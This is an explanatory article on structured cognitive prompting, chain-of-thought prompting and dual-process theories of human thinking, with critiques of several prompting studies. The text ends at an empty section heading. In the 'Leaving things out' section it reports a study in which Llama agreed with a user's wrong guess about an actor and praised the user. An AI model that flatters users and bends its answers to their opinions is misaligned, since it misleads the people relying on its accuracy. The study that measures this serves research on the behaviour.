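# Structured cognitive prompting and System 2 reasoning in language models

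## Slow thinking, language models and four meanings of "induced"

Structured cognitive prompting is a family of methods that direct a large language model to solve a problem through named mental operations, such as clarifying the goal, breaking the problem into parts, abstracting from its details or recognising a familiar pattern. These methods change only the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The operations come from cognitive psychology, as does much of the language researchers use to describe the results. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking ("System 1") from slow, deliberate thinking ("System 2"), and a good prompt supposedly moves a model from the first to the second. Whether any prompt does so depends largely on what it means to "induce" slow thinking in a machine that produces text one small piece at a time.

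### One token at a time

A language model takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a fragment of one), how probable that token is as the next. A program picks one, either the likeliest or a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a hundred tokens takes a hundred runs. If $q$ is the prompt and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

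$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Everything the model has already written sits to the right of the bar, as input. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function without memory, so anything it should use from an earlier call has to go back into the text.

The position of the answer in the text therefore matters. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use the example of a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. If the model answers immediately, it must do both the subtraction and the addition in the computation that produces a single number, and the size of the network limits that computation. If the model first writes that 23 − 20 = 3, the 3 becomes input and only 3 + 6 remains.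 In their illustration, the model answered 27 without steps and 9 with them. A written step gives the model another round of computation and stores an intermediate result, right or wrong, where the next step can use it.

### Two ways of asking for steps

Such a series of intermediate steps before the final answer is called a chain of thought. In early 2022 large models were still poor at school arithmetic, and making them larger had not helped enough. Wei and colleagues put worked examples into the prompt. In one, a man with 5 tennis balls buys 2 cans of 3, and the solution states that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. With eight such examples before the question, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

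They also tested which features of the examples improved accuracy. In one variant, the model wrote as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. This gave it extra tokens with no content, and accuracy was about the same as without steps. The control was limited, because a written-out solution is longer than its equation and so gives the model more tokens than the dots did. In another variant, the steps came after the answer. If the examples had merely helped the model retrieve relevant knowledge, this order should also have improved accuracy, but it didn't. For the two models tested, the gain therefore seems to have come from meaningful steps written before the answer, where the model could use them.

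A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and added the same sentence, "Let's think step by step", to every question, whatever its subject. They called the model twice. In the first call it produced the steps. In the second it received the question, the steps and a phrase to complete, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples still did better on the same model, at 48.7%, but the added sentence achieved most of that gain without containing any information about arithmetic.

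Kojima and colleagues called the problems on which this helped "system-2 tasks". The label comes from a body of psychology with its own quarrels.

### Fast and slow thinking in people

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the two systems famous, and most people who use the terms follow his description of a quick, effortless, intuitive system (System 1) that does most of our thinking and a slow, effortful one (System 2) that can check it. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, gives an example of each. Recognising your maths teacher's face as she walks in uses System 1, while finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator uses System 2, because the answer doesn't come to mind without effort.

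The interesting cases are those where a number does come to mind immediately. Suppose a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1.00 dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The first answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, which is wrong because the bat would then cost 1.10 dollars and the pair 1.20 dollars. If the ball costs $b$ cents, the bat costs $b + 100$, so $2b + 100 = 110$ and the ball costs 5 cents.

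Frederick had decent evidence that the wrong answer, 10 cents, comes to mind first. It was the dominant error. People who got the problem right had often written 10 cents in the margin and crossed it out, never the other way round. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did far better on a version in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, which requires the same algebra but has no tempting wrong answer.

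Slow thinking can leave a mistaken intuition unchanged, despite the popular view that a moment's reflection would correct it. In 59 studies with 72,310 participants, reported in *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions*, Meyer and Frederick (2023) found that the error often survived whatever further reflection they could provoke. Many people stood by 10 cents even when confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicts it.

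That result is consistent with a stricter version of the theory, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) set out in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*. They write of Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead of System 1 and System 2, labels Stanovich had introduced as generic terms in 1999, because the older labels suggest two places in the brain and the fast side is made up of many different processes. They define the difference narrowly. Type 2 processing loads working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about, and it supports hypothetical thinking, which means keeping a supposition separate from one's beliefs about the world and working out what would follow from it. Type 1 processing runs by itself and does not need working memory. The other familiar contrasts (fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, biased and correct) often but not always accompany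 this difference. Evans and Stanovich count among the field's persistent fallacies the beliefs that Type 2 thinking always gives right answers and that quick thinking must be Type 1.

In their model, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may or may not step in. The better evidence comes from experiments that hamper Type 2 processing. People judging whether an argument is valid tend to accept it if they believe its conclusion. When they are under time pressure or have to remember something else, they rely more on belief and less on logic. If these conditions only made the task harder, their answers should have become more random instead.

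### Two kinds or one scale

Some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. Attention, effort and speed all come in degrees, so intuition and deliberation might be the ends of one scale. Evans and Stanovich reply that these critics confuse types with modes, because a person can do Type 2 thinking with any degree of care and it is still Type 2 thinking. Arie Kruglanski, a leading advocate of the single-process view, argued in *Only One?* (2013) that their model looks much like the one-process account it is meant to oppose. Wim De Neys, in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, finds no good evidence that would settle the question and thinks psychologists should drop it, since an answer would not tell them how the underlying mechanisms work.

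*Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) presents the one-scale view as a model and reports an experiment. Participants learned how five lights in a row depended on their neighbours. Each light was always the same as the next one, or always the opposite. They then answered questions about every pair, up to four steps apart, and half of them had 5 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy even for neighbouring lights, with no special collapse for distant ones. The researchers had expected answers about distant lights to fall to guessing while those about neighbours stayed accurate, as should happen if the time limit prevented slow thinking.

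Their explanation is that people under pressure go through the same steps and make more mistakes at each. Suppose every step goes wrong with probability $p_e$. Since a light is either on or off, two errors cancel, and the final answer is right whenever the number of errors is even. Over $n$ steps this works out to

$$p_{\text{correct}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+(1-2p_e)^n\right)$$

With $p_e = 0.1$ the formula gives 90% for neighbours and about 70% at four steps; with $p_e = 0.3$ it gives 70% and 51%. A rise in $p_e$ can therefore explain the effect of hurry without a second system dropping out. This is only limited evidence against two processes, because the case for them is strongest in problems with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem, and the lights offer no such answer. Prystawski and Goodman also allow that careful reasoning interrupted by a time limit might produce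 similar data.

### Why AI researchers borrowed the terms

A model that goes straight to the answer resembles someone blurting out 10 cents, and a model that writes steps first resembles someone doing the algebra. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines "System-1 models" as those that answer directly without showing intermediate steps, and "System-2 models" as those that generate their reasoning explicitly. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same contrast to separate ordinary language models from reasoning models. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed), to write a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two early examples, write their steps without being prompted to.

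These definitions classify models by the text they produce, whereas Evans and Stanovich classify thinking by whether it draws on working memory. The two criteria can give different results. A person who silently works out the price of the ball is doing Type 2 thinking, while one who recites a memorised proof aloud probably isn't. The comparison still has some merit, because a model's written steps hold intermediate results for later use, which is roughly what working memory does. But the text keeps thousands of tokens word for word, whereas human working memory is so small that a second task can crowd out the first. Psychologists rely on this limit to detect Type 2 thinking.

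The two-system account also fits the mechanism of a language model badly, because the same network, running in the same way, produces both the quick answer and every token of the careful one. If this resembles any theory of human thought, it is the single-process account, with one process run more or fewer times. Li and colleagues credit System 2 with more accurate and rational decisions, which is close to the fallacy that Evans and Stanovich criticize. Ji and colleagues are more cautious and rate plain chain-of-thought prompting as only "weak" System 2, because errors accumulate along the chain and the steps run in a single line, without the reflection and backtracking of a human solver.

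### Four claims in one word

If a researcher asks a model to break each problem into parts before answering, and reports that the prompt induced decomposition, "induced" could have four meanings. It could mean that the parts appear in the text (appearance), that accuracy rises (accuracy), that different parts would have led to a different answer (dependence), or that the process resembles what people do when they decompose a problem (resemblance). Each meaning needs its own evidence, and each can hold while the next one fails.

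The appearance of slow thinking is the easiest of the four to induce. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, small models given worked examples wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought, and scored lower than they had without them. Even sensible steps don't guarantee a higher score. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Kojima and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 68.8% to 64.6% when they asked for steps, although much of the reasoning was logically sound.

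Accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the operation. Kojima and colleagues report an example from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Without any steps, the model scored 12.7% with one phrase for drawing out the final answer and 54.3% with another, "The answer is". Guessing should score about 50%, so the lower figure presumably means that much of the output was not a usable yes or no. When asked for steps, the model scored 54.8% with the first phrase and 52.3% with the second. Step-by-step reasoning therefore gained 42 points or lost 2, depending on the phrase. A structured prompt that also gets the model to answer in a usable form could show a large gain even if its operations contributed nothing.

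Testing whether an answer depends on the steps requires changing or removing them and seeing whether the answer changes. Wei and colleagues ran a crude version of this test by putting the steps after the answer, and the gain disappeared. This shows that having the steps first mattered on average, but not that any particular step mattered in any particular problem. When they read 50 correct solutions from LaMDA, an earlier Google model, they found two that had reached the right answer by coincidence despite wrong reasoning.

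Resemblance is harder still to establish. A long-division program depends on every remainder it computes, but that doesn't show that it thinks like a student. Prystawski and Goodman trained small language models on the five lights and had them predict each light from the one before, so that the answer depended on the intermediate values by construction. When they took the predictions from an earlier layer of the network, which leaves less computation for each step, accuracy fell in much the same way as it did for people in a hurry. The likeness between the two accuracy curves makes a similar process more plausible, but other processes could produce the same curve.

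Resembling human deliberation would not make a model accurate, either. Many of the people whom Meyer and Frederick pressed to reconsider did so and still answered 10 cents. A prompt that faithfully reproduced human deliberation would presumably reproduce this error too.

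## Cognitive prompting: eight named operations in one prompt

The simplest way to get a model to use named operations is to list them in the prompt. Kramer and Baumann (2024) did this with eight operations in *Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting* and called the method cognitive prompting. The model receives the list with the problem and works through the operations in one continuous answer. Kramer and Baumann present the operations as an imitation of human problem-solving and report that they significantly improve accuracy on school arithmetic.

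### Older accounts of problem-solving

Suppose a school with 20 teachers needs 50 rolls for a breakfast. It already has 8, and the bakery sells rolls in bags of 6. How many bags should the school buy?

In *How to Solve It* (1945), the mathematician George Polya advised students to understand the problem, make a plan, carry it out and review the solution. Understanding begins with asking what the unknown is (the number of bags), what the data are (50, 8 and 6) and what the condition is (the old rolls and the new ones must add up to 50). In the 1957 edition, Polya also recommended introducing suitable notation and, if the data and the unknown have no immediate connection, looking for an auxiliary problem that connects them.

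Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped found both artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, described problem-solving as a search from the present state to a goal. Their General Problem Solver program of the late 1950s used means-ends analysis, in which the solver finds the difference between the present state and the goal, then looks for an action that reduces it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a smaller goal. In the school example, the difference is the shortage of 42 rolls, and each bag reduces it by 6.

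John Anderson's ACT-R is a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of the mind that psychologists can use to simulate particular tasks. It separates declarative knowledge (facts, such as 6 × 7 = 42) from procedural knowledge (rules of the form "if this is the goal, do that").

Kramer and Baumann's operations resemble steps in these accounts, but their prompt only lists the operations and has no mechanism for deciding which comes next. In means-ends analysis, the remaining difference from the goal determines the next action, and in ACT-R, the current goal determines which rules apply. The paper also draws less on psychology than its presentation suggests. An October 2024 draft cites one work of psychology, on ACT-R, and the November version cites none.

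### The eight operations

The October draft includes a problem that Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, solved with the general form of the prompt. John drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 mph, then turns back. He spends the next 4 hours trying to get home, with 2 hours in standstill traffic, half an hour at 30 mph and the rest at 80 mph. The task is to find how far from home he is at the end of those 4 hours.

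*Goal clarification* fixes the outcome that all later operations should serve, here John's distance from home. *Decomposition* breaks the problem $P$ into smaller problems $P_1, \dots, P_n$. The model separated the outward drive from the times and distances of the return. *Filtering* selects the relevant part of the information, $I_{\text{rel}} \subseteq I$. The model listed every speed and time, which was reasonable because the problem contains no superfluous numbers. *Reorganization* rearranges the information to make its structure visible. The model laid out the return trip stretch by stretch and calculated that 1.5 hours remained for the last stretch.

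*Pattern recognition* looks for recurring relationships, such as distance = speed × time, that connect the problem to known solutions. *Abstraction* extracts a broader principle from the patterns, and *generalization* applies that principle to the larger problem or to similar ones. *Integration* combines the partial solutions $Q_i$ into the final answer $Q$.

Llama's text for these last operations fits the definitions less well. Under "generalization" it did three multiplications, which gave 180 miles out and 15 and 120 miles back. Under "integration" it added the last two and subtracted the sum from 180, which gave the correct answer, 45 miles. But the principle it had written under "abstraction" was that the total distance travelled is the sum of all stretches, including the outward drive. Applied as written, this gives 315 miles, the distance John has driven rather than his distance from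 home. The subtraction did not come from this principle, so in this one case the abstraction seems to have contributed little to the answer. The prompt did work in the first of the four senses of "induced", appearance, because the model went through the whole list.

### Choosing a sequence

Kramer and Baumann state the choice of operations as an optimisation problem. Let $C$ be the set of available operations, $S = (s_1, \dots, s_k)$ a sequence of $k$ of them, and $f(S)$ the performance that results, for example the share of problems solved. The best sequence is then

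$$S^*=\arg\max_{S\subseteq C} f(S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |S|=k,\; s_1=\text{goal clarification},\; s_k=\text{integration}$$

This is the highest-scoring sequence of length $k$ that begins by clarifying the goal and ends by integrating the results. The notation is a little loose, since $S \subseteq C$ describes a set and the order must also be chosen. If no operation repeats, there are 720 such sequences of length eight and 1,957 of all lengths from two to eight.

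Kramer and Baumann didn't search through the possible orders. They settled on a fixed one in preliminary experiments that they don't describe, so the formula states an aim more than a procedure. They call the variant with this order deterministic. In the self-adaptive variant, the prompt contains the same list with an instruction to choose the most suitable operation at each step and explain the reasoning before moving on. This doesn't maximise $f$ either, because the model has no score to go by while it writes and generates the name of the next operation the same way it generates any other word.

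The hybrid variant adds summaries of earlier solutions to the self-adaptive prompt for new problems. To produce them, the model first solves some problems with cognitive prompting and briefly summarizes each successful solution. Identifying the successful solutions requires an answer key, which the other two variants lack.

### The rolls problem in the arithmetic prompt

Performance improved further when the descriptions of the operations suited the subject, according to Kramer (2024), in *Cognitive Prompting in LLMs*, an explainer for general readers. The full arithmetic version appears in *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* (2025), whose authors later tested it against operations run as separate calls. It keeps the eight labels and gives each a new instruction. A good solution to the rolls problem would look roughly like this:

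| Label | Instruction in the arithmetic prompt | The rolls problem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal clarification | Restate the problem in your own words | How many bags of 6 bring 8 rolls up to 50? |
| Decomposition | List the given information | 20 teachers, 50 rolls needed, 8 in stock, 6 in a bag |
| Filtering | Identify what you need to find | The number of bags |
| Reorganization | Assign variables to the unknowns | Call it $b$ |
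| Pattern recognition | Define each variable clearly | $b$ is the number of bags to buy, each holding 6 rolls |
| Abstraction | Set up equations based on the problem | $8 + 6b = 50$ |
| Generalization | Solve the equations step by step | $6b = 42$, so $b = 7$ |
| Integration | Verify your solution with the given information | $8 + 6 \times 7 = 50$ |

The answer is 7 bags, and the procedure is sound, but most of the labels don't match the operations that Kramer and Baumann defined. Defining a variable doesn't involve recognising a pattern, and solving $6b = 42$ doesn't apply a principle to a wider class of problems. Decomposition in their sense would split the task into two smaller ones (finding how many rolls are missing, then how many bags hold that many), whereas the instruction here is only to list the data.

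Filtering is the most awkward case because this problem needs it. The 20 teachers are irrelevant to the answer, and a solver who uses the number will go wrong. Filtering, as Kramer and Baumann define it, would remove the number. In the arithmetic prompt, the "decomposition" step puts it on the list, and no later step removes it. A capable model will probably ignore the teachers anyway, but it will do so without a filtering step.

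The mismatch may have a simple cause. A table in the October draft adapts the general operations to several fields, and its mathematics column has nine instructions for eight operations. The column seems to be an ordinary list of algebra steps, with the labels added afterwards in order. The labels fit much better in other fields. In ethics, pattern recognition becomes identifying similar cases, and in scientific inquiry, generalization becomes applying the findings broadly. But the method's main results are in mathematics. A higher score with the arithmetic prompt would be evidence for naming the unknown, setting up an equation and checking the result, much as Polya advised, but little evidence for pattern recognition or generalization.

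### Results on school arithmetic

Kramer and Baumann ran their experiments on the test problems of GSM8K, the school arithmetic dataset on which Wei and colleagues had tried worked examples. They used two sizes each of three model families from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion), with three repetitions. The baseline was zero-shot prompting, which gives the model the problem without any solved examples. They report consistent gains over this baseline in both size classes, proportionally larger for the smaller models. The hybrid variant gave the best results overall, and they highlight its score of 95% with Llama 70B.

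For the same model, Kramer's explainer gives about 87% without cognitive prompting, 89% with the fixed order and 91% with the self-chosen order. If these October figures still held in November, the hybrid gained about eight points over the baseline, and half of that gain came only with the summaries of solved problems.

Including solved problems in a prompt raises scores even without cognitive operations. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 95.1% on GSM8K for Llama 3.1 70B with eight worked examples and a chain of thought. This matches the hybrid's score, using a method that was already ordinary in 2022. Meta's prompt and scoring may have differed from Kramer and Baumann's, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it casts doubt on whether the operations added anything to the examples. Giving the model the same summaries without the list of operations would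 have shown whether they did, but Kramer and Baumann report no such test.

Some of the models also had little room to improve. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 95.9% for the instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model and 91.6% for the 7-billion one, and Kramer and Baumann remark that the larger Qwen did very well with zero-shot prompting. They call the overall improvement significant but report no statistical test. They count roughly 1,500 test problems, which gives a score near 90% a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the difference between 87% and 89% is small enough to need such a test.

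The term "zero-shot" also doesn't specify whether the baseline models wrote out steps. The models of 2022 often needed prompting to do so, but newer ones tend to write steps unprompted. *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* shows Llama 3.1 8B going through Euclid's algorithm line by line when asked only for the greatest common divisor of three numbers (it got 3 instead of 21 because of a wrong remainder). A baseline of 87% suggests that Llama 70B also wrote steps. If so, the two to four points it gained without solved examples are the value of structured steps over unstructured ones. That comparison is more interesting than steps against no steps, though the effect is much smaller.

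The scoring also adds some uncertainty. Models sometimes replied with a Python program instead of a number, and Kramer and Baumann ran the program and accepted its output if it was correct. In those cases the computer did the arithmetic, so a prompt that happened to elicit more programs would score higher for reasons unrelated to human-like thinking.

### What the model chose for itself

When allowed to choose which operations to apply, Llama 70B used few of them. Its most frequent sequence was goal clarification, then decomposition, then pattern recognition. Short sequences were far more common than long ones. Kramer and Baumann saw similar behaviour in the other models. They take the frequency of this three-step sequence as a sign that it plays a fundamental role.

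The finding complicates the case for the method at least as much as it supports it. The sequence ends without integration, which the formal statement requires as the last step. The key to the chart of frequent sequences lists only five operations, so the other three (filtering, abstraction and integration) apparently did not appear in the common sequences. Yet the self-chosen order did better than the full list, at least on the two Llama models for which Kramer describes both results. A model therefore doesn't seem to need all eight operations for problems of this difficulty.

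It is also hard to tell from the three labels what the model did under them. It had to do the arithmetic somewhere, but none of the three operations is defined as calculation, so the arithmetic presumably appeared under "pattern recognition" or after the last heading. Counting labels measures only how often the names appear, which is the weakest of the four senses of "induced". Testing whether the names affect the model's output would require keeping the instructions and removing, swapping or reordering the labels, which Kramer and Baumann did not try.

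### The commonsense tasks that disappeared

*Unlocking Structured Thinking in Language Models with Cognitive Prompting* has three versions, dated 3 October, 15 October and 30 November 2024. The October versions covered only Llama models but included a second kind of task, in which the model judged an everyday statement "wrong" or "not wrong". One example was "I made a cake without sugar for the diabetic patient." The list of operations for these tasks had a ninth, called "reasoning". For this example, Llama 8B clarified the goal, set aside the occasion and the recipe as irrelevant, recalled that diabetic patients usually avoid sugar, and after further discussion answered "not wrong".

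The self-chosen order helped the smaller model considerably. With the 70B model, cognitive prompting improved arithmetic but lowered accuracy on the commonsense tasks. Kramer and Baumann attributed the drop to too many reasoning steps and compared it to overfitting, in which a model fits chance features of its training data. The comparison is loose, because prompting doesn't fit a model to data. The drop is believable, and Kojima and colleagues had seen a similar one on everyday knowledge when they asked models to reason in steps.

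The November version, a six-page conference paper, omits the commonsense tasks, possibly for lack of space. Kramer and Baumann conclude there that the method is highly adaptable across diverse tasks. However, the paper reports results only for arithmetic, and their earlier experiments had found a task on which the method hurt performance.

### Guilford's model and a programming language

A follow-up paper, *Cognitive Prompts Using Guilford's Structure of Intellect Model* (Kramer, 2025), replaces the eight operations with a classification by the psychologist J. P. Guilford. The classification has three dimensions: five operations, five types of content (such as symbolic or semantic) and six types of product (such as classes, relations or implications), which give 150 combinations. The operations are cognition (recognising and understanding), memory, divergent production (generating many ideas),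 convergent production (finding the single best one) and evaluation. The prompt instructs the model to select one item from each dimension and structure its response accordingly.

Guilford's categories classify kinds of ability, so they don't prescribe an order of steps. Even the rolls problem requires several of the operations: understanding the question, remembering the multiplication table, converging on 7 and evaluating the result. A prompt that has the model select only one operation fits such a problem worse than the original list did.

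The evidence consists of one illustration. Kramer gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short passage about technological change, globalization and the dilemmas of policy makers. The passage contains no question. The model selected the categories cognition, semantic content and relations, then wrote a paragraph saying that innovation disrupts traditional industries and that governments must balance growth with sustainability. Kramer concludes that the prompt made the response clearer, but the paper includes no benchmark and no response written without the prompt for comparison. The prompt was also partly fitted to the example, since its descriptions of the categories already mention economic trends and policy challenges. Kramer presents the paper as a position paper, and it provides almost no evidence that Guilford's categories help a model reason.

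In *Cognitive BASIC*, Kramer (2025) criticises cognitive prompting for relying on "implicit execution", in which the model decides how to follow the instructions and its intermediate states are hard to check. Kramer proposes using a small program with numbered lines, modelled on BASIC, a beginners' programming language from the 1960s. The model acts as the interpreter, and after each line it logs what it has done and what its memory now contains, with declarative and procedural knowledge in separate fields, as in the cognitive architecture ACT-R.

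Kramer tested this on 25 scenarios with contradictory statements. Each model had to extract the statements, detect the contradiction and reconcile the two sides. IBM's granite3.3 completed the whole chain in 88% of cases and mistral:7b in 80%. OpenAI's gpt-oss:20b extracted the statements correctly in 96% of cases but completed the chain in only 60%, because it often failed to detect that the statements conflicted. A model can thus reach the line that calls for an operation and still fail to perform it, though the log makes such failures visible. Kramer did not compare the program with simply asking the models to find the contradiction, so it is unclear whether the program helps.

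## Prompts that ask for one operation at a time

When a prompt with eight operations raises a model's score, it is unclear which operation was responsible. From 2022 to 2024, several teams wrote prompts around a single operation and compared them with simpler prompts on the same model. The models they used (versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2) and the scores are now out of date, but the comparisons are still informative if the model also wrote out steps in response to the simpler prompt. If it answered directly, the gain might have come from writing anything sensible before the answer, rather than from the specific operation.

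### Clarifying the question

In 2023, GPT-4 was unreliable on questions such as whether Mother Teresa was born in an even month. She was born in August, the eighth month, but the model might reply that August is odd. In *Rephrase and Respond*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found from the model's explanations that it sometimes interpreted "even month" as a month with an even number of days. To address this, they had the model restate the question before answering it, using prompts such as "Reword and elaborate on the inquiry, then provide an answer."

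Average accuracy over ten tasks rose from 65.0% to 89.8%, and four other wordings of the prompt came within three points of that. But the baseline was the question alone, and the largest gain came on a task with little to clarify: "Take the last letters of these words and concatenate them." With four names, GPT-4's accuracy on this task rose from 21% to 87%. A model that elaborates on the instruction probably starts spelling out the procedure, which would make this chain-of-thought prompting. On CommonsenseQA, where Deng and colleagues considered the questions already clear, the gain was 1.4 points, or three answers out of 220.

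Two further tests compared rephrasing directly with "Let's think step by step". In one, GPT-4 had to supply the missing first character of a four-character Chinese idiom. It got 34 of 105 right with the bare question, 33 with step-by-step reasoning and 37 with rephrasing, so neither prompt helped much. Restating a question can't supply an idiom that the model fails to recall. The other test used StereoSet, which offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an irrelevant continuation of a sentence. Rephrasing raised the score for avoiding irrelevant continuations from 84.1% to 97.7%, while asking for steps left it unchanged.

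In a two-model variant, GPT-4 rephrased questions and Vicuna, a much weaker open model, answered them. On five tasks, Vicuna scored 3.6 to 5 points higher with GPT-4's rephrasings than with its own. Better rephrasing therefore helps, but by much less than the headline figures might suggest. Weaker models were also poor at rephrasing questions for themselves. Both Vicuna and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse with the method than without it when judging whether sentences about sports were plausible.

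### Breaking a problem into parts

The strongest results for any single operation come from least-to-most prompting. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) borrowed the name from educational psychology. The model first breaks the problem into a list of easier ones, then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. Worked examples in the prompt demonstrate both stages.

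Joining last letters shows how this works. For the list "think, machine, learning" the answer is "keg". In the least-to-most example, the solution takes "ke" from the shorter list "think, machine" and adds "g". If $s_k$ is the answer for the first $k$ words and $\ell(w_k)$ is the last letter of word $k$, every step has the same form:

$$s_k = s_{k-1}\,\ell(w_k)$$

The chain-of-thought prompt contained the same two lists, but its solution to the longer one started from scratch, listing all three letters and joining them at once. The example lists had two or three words, and the test lists had up to twelve. On twelve words, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, scored 74.0% with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with a chain of thought. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples raised its score only to 38.4%.

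The scores at different lengths also suggest why. If each added letter goes wrong independently with the same probability $p$, accuracy on $n$ words is $(1-p)^{n-1}$. The reported scores then imply a $p$ of about 2% at four words and 3% at twelve for least-to-most prompting, compared with about 6% and 10% for chain of thought. With decomposition, each step stayed nearly as reliable on long lists as on short ones, while the ordinary chain of thought made more errors per letter as the list grew.

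The difference was even larger on SCAN, an artificial language of commands in which the model has to translate, for example, "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. On the longest commands, accuracy was 99.7% with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with a chain of thought. This comparison is among the best controlled in this literature, because both prompts contained the same 14 translation examples and only the least-to-most version had the model split the command first.

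Still, people had worked out how to split the commands and had written eight examples into the prompt, so the model was following their procedure. School arithmetic is harder in this respect because each problem has to be split differently. On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting scored 62.4%, against 60.9% for a chain of thought. The gain came mainly from problems that need five or more steps (45.2% against 39.1%), while accuracy on two-step problems fell by two points. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the problems it had failed if a person wrote the decomposition for it, so the difficult part was finding the decomposition, and the prompt helped little with that. Examples from one field also didn't carry over to another, so a prompt that shows how to split up word problems doesn't teach a model to split up a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

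Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, tried to get models to break problems into steps without showing them examples. They replaced "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", followed by an instruction to carry out the plan. This is close to Polya's advice to students. Of 100 sampled answers, 90 contained a plan. Average accuracy on six arithmetic datasets rose from 70.4% to 72.9% with text-davinci-003, a later model of the GPT-3 family. A longer prompt that also told the model to extract the variables and pay attention to its calculations scored 76.7%.

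That last figure is probably too high. Wang and colleagues tried several wordings of the longer prompt on each dataset and used the best one in their main results. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, three wordings scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%, and the main results list only the last. To make the test fair, they would have needed to choose the wording using other problems.

The error analysis is more informative. In a sample of 100 GSM8K problems, missing steps caused 12 wrong answers with step-by-step prompting and 7 with the longer prompt. A plan should prevent this kind of error. Misunderstandings of the problem were far more common, and their number stayed at 27 even though the longer prompt begins by telling the model to understand the problem.

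### Leaving things out

Researchers have tested real models on problems with irrelevant details like the 20 teachers in the rolls problem. In one, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has 3 times as many and then adds 10, and Max has 1000 more books than Mary. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, included Max's books in its equation and answered that Mary has 328 pieces of candy instead of 25.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, handled prompts that contain irrelevant text with two model calls. In the first, the model rewrites the text without the irrelevant parts. In the second, it answers from the rewritten text alone. The name comes from their comparison of this deliberate rewriting to System 2 and of the network's own attention mechanism to System 1. That mechanism automatically computes how much each part of the text should influence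 the next token, and it tends to give some weight to nearly everything.

The experiment used 100 problems from GSM8K, each with one distracting sentence added. When the sentence was on the same topic as the problem, filtering raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. Llama wrote out its steps both with and without filtering, so this is a gain over an ordinary chain of thought. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

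Users' opinions can also distract a model. A user asked Llama which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar, adding that they thought it was Johnny Depp but weren't sure. Llama agreed and praised the user. After removing the opinion from the question, Llama correctly answered Keanu Reeves. Across 200 questions with such remarks, its accuracy was 62.8% without filtering and 80.3% with it, close to the 82.0% it reached when users had given no opinion.

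Weston and Sukhbaatar then left the original text in the prompt next to the filtered version, and accuracy fell to 74.5% because the prompt still contained the opinion. Part of the benefit therefore depended on removing the original text, which is evidence for "induced" in the sense of dependence. A single prompt like Kramer and Baumann's can't filter this way, because anything the model disregards stays in its input.

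With this design, the second call can't recover an important sentence if the model cuts it. When the user's suggestion was right, the unfiltered model scored higher than it did without any suggestion, but filtering removed the suggestion and lost this advantage. The method did not always find the distraction, and weaker models sometimes cut off long passages, such as a poem, that they were supposed to copy.

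### Stepping back to a principle

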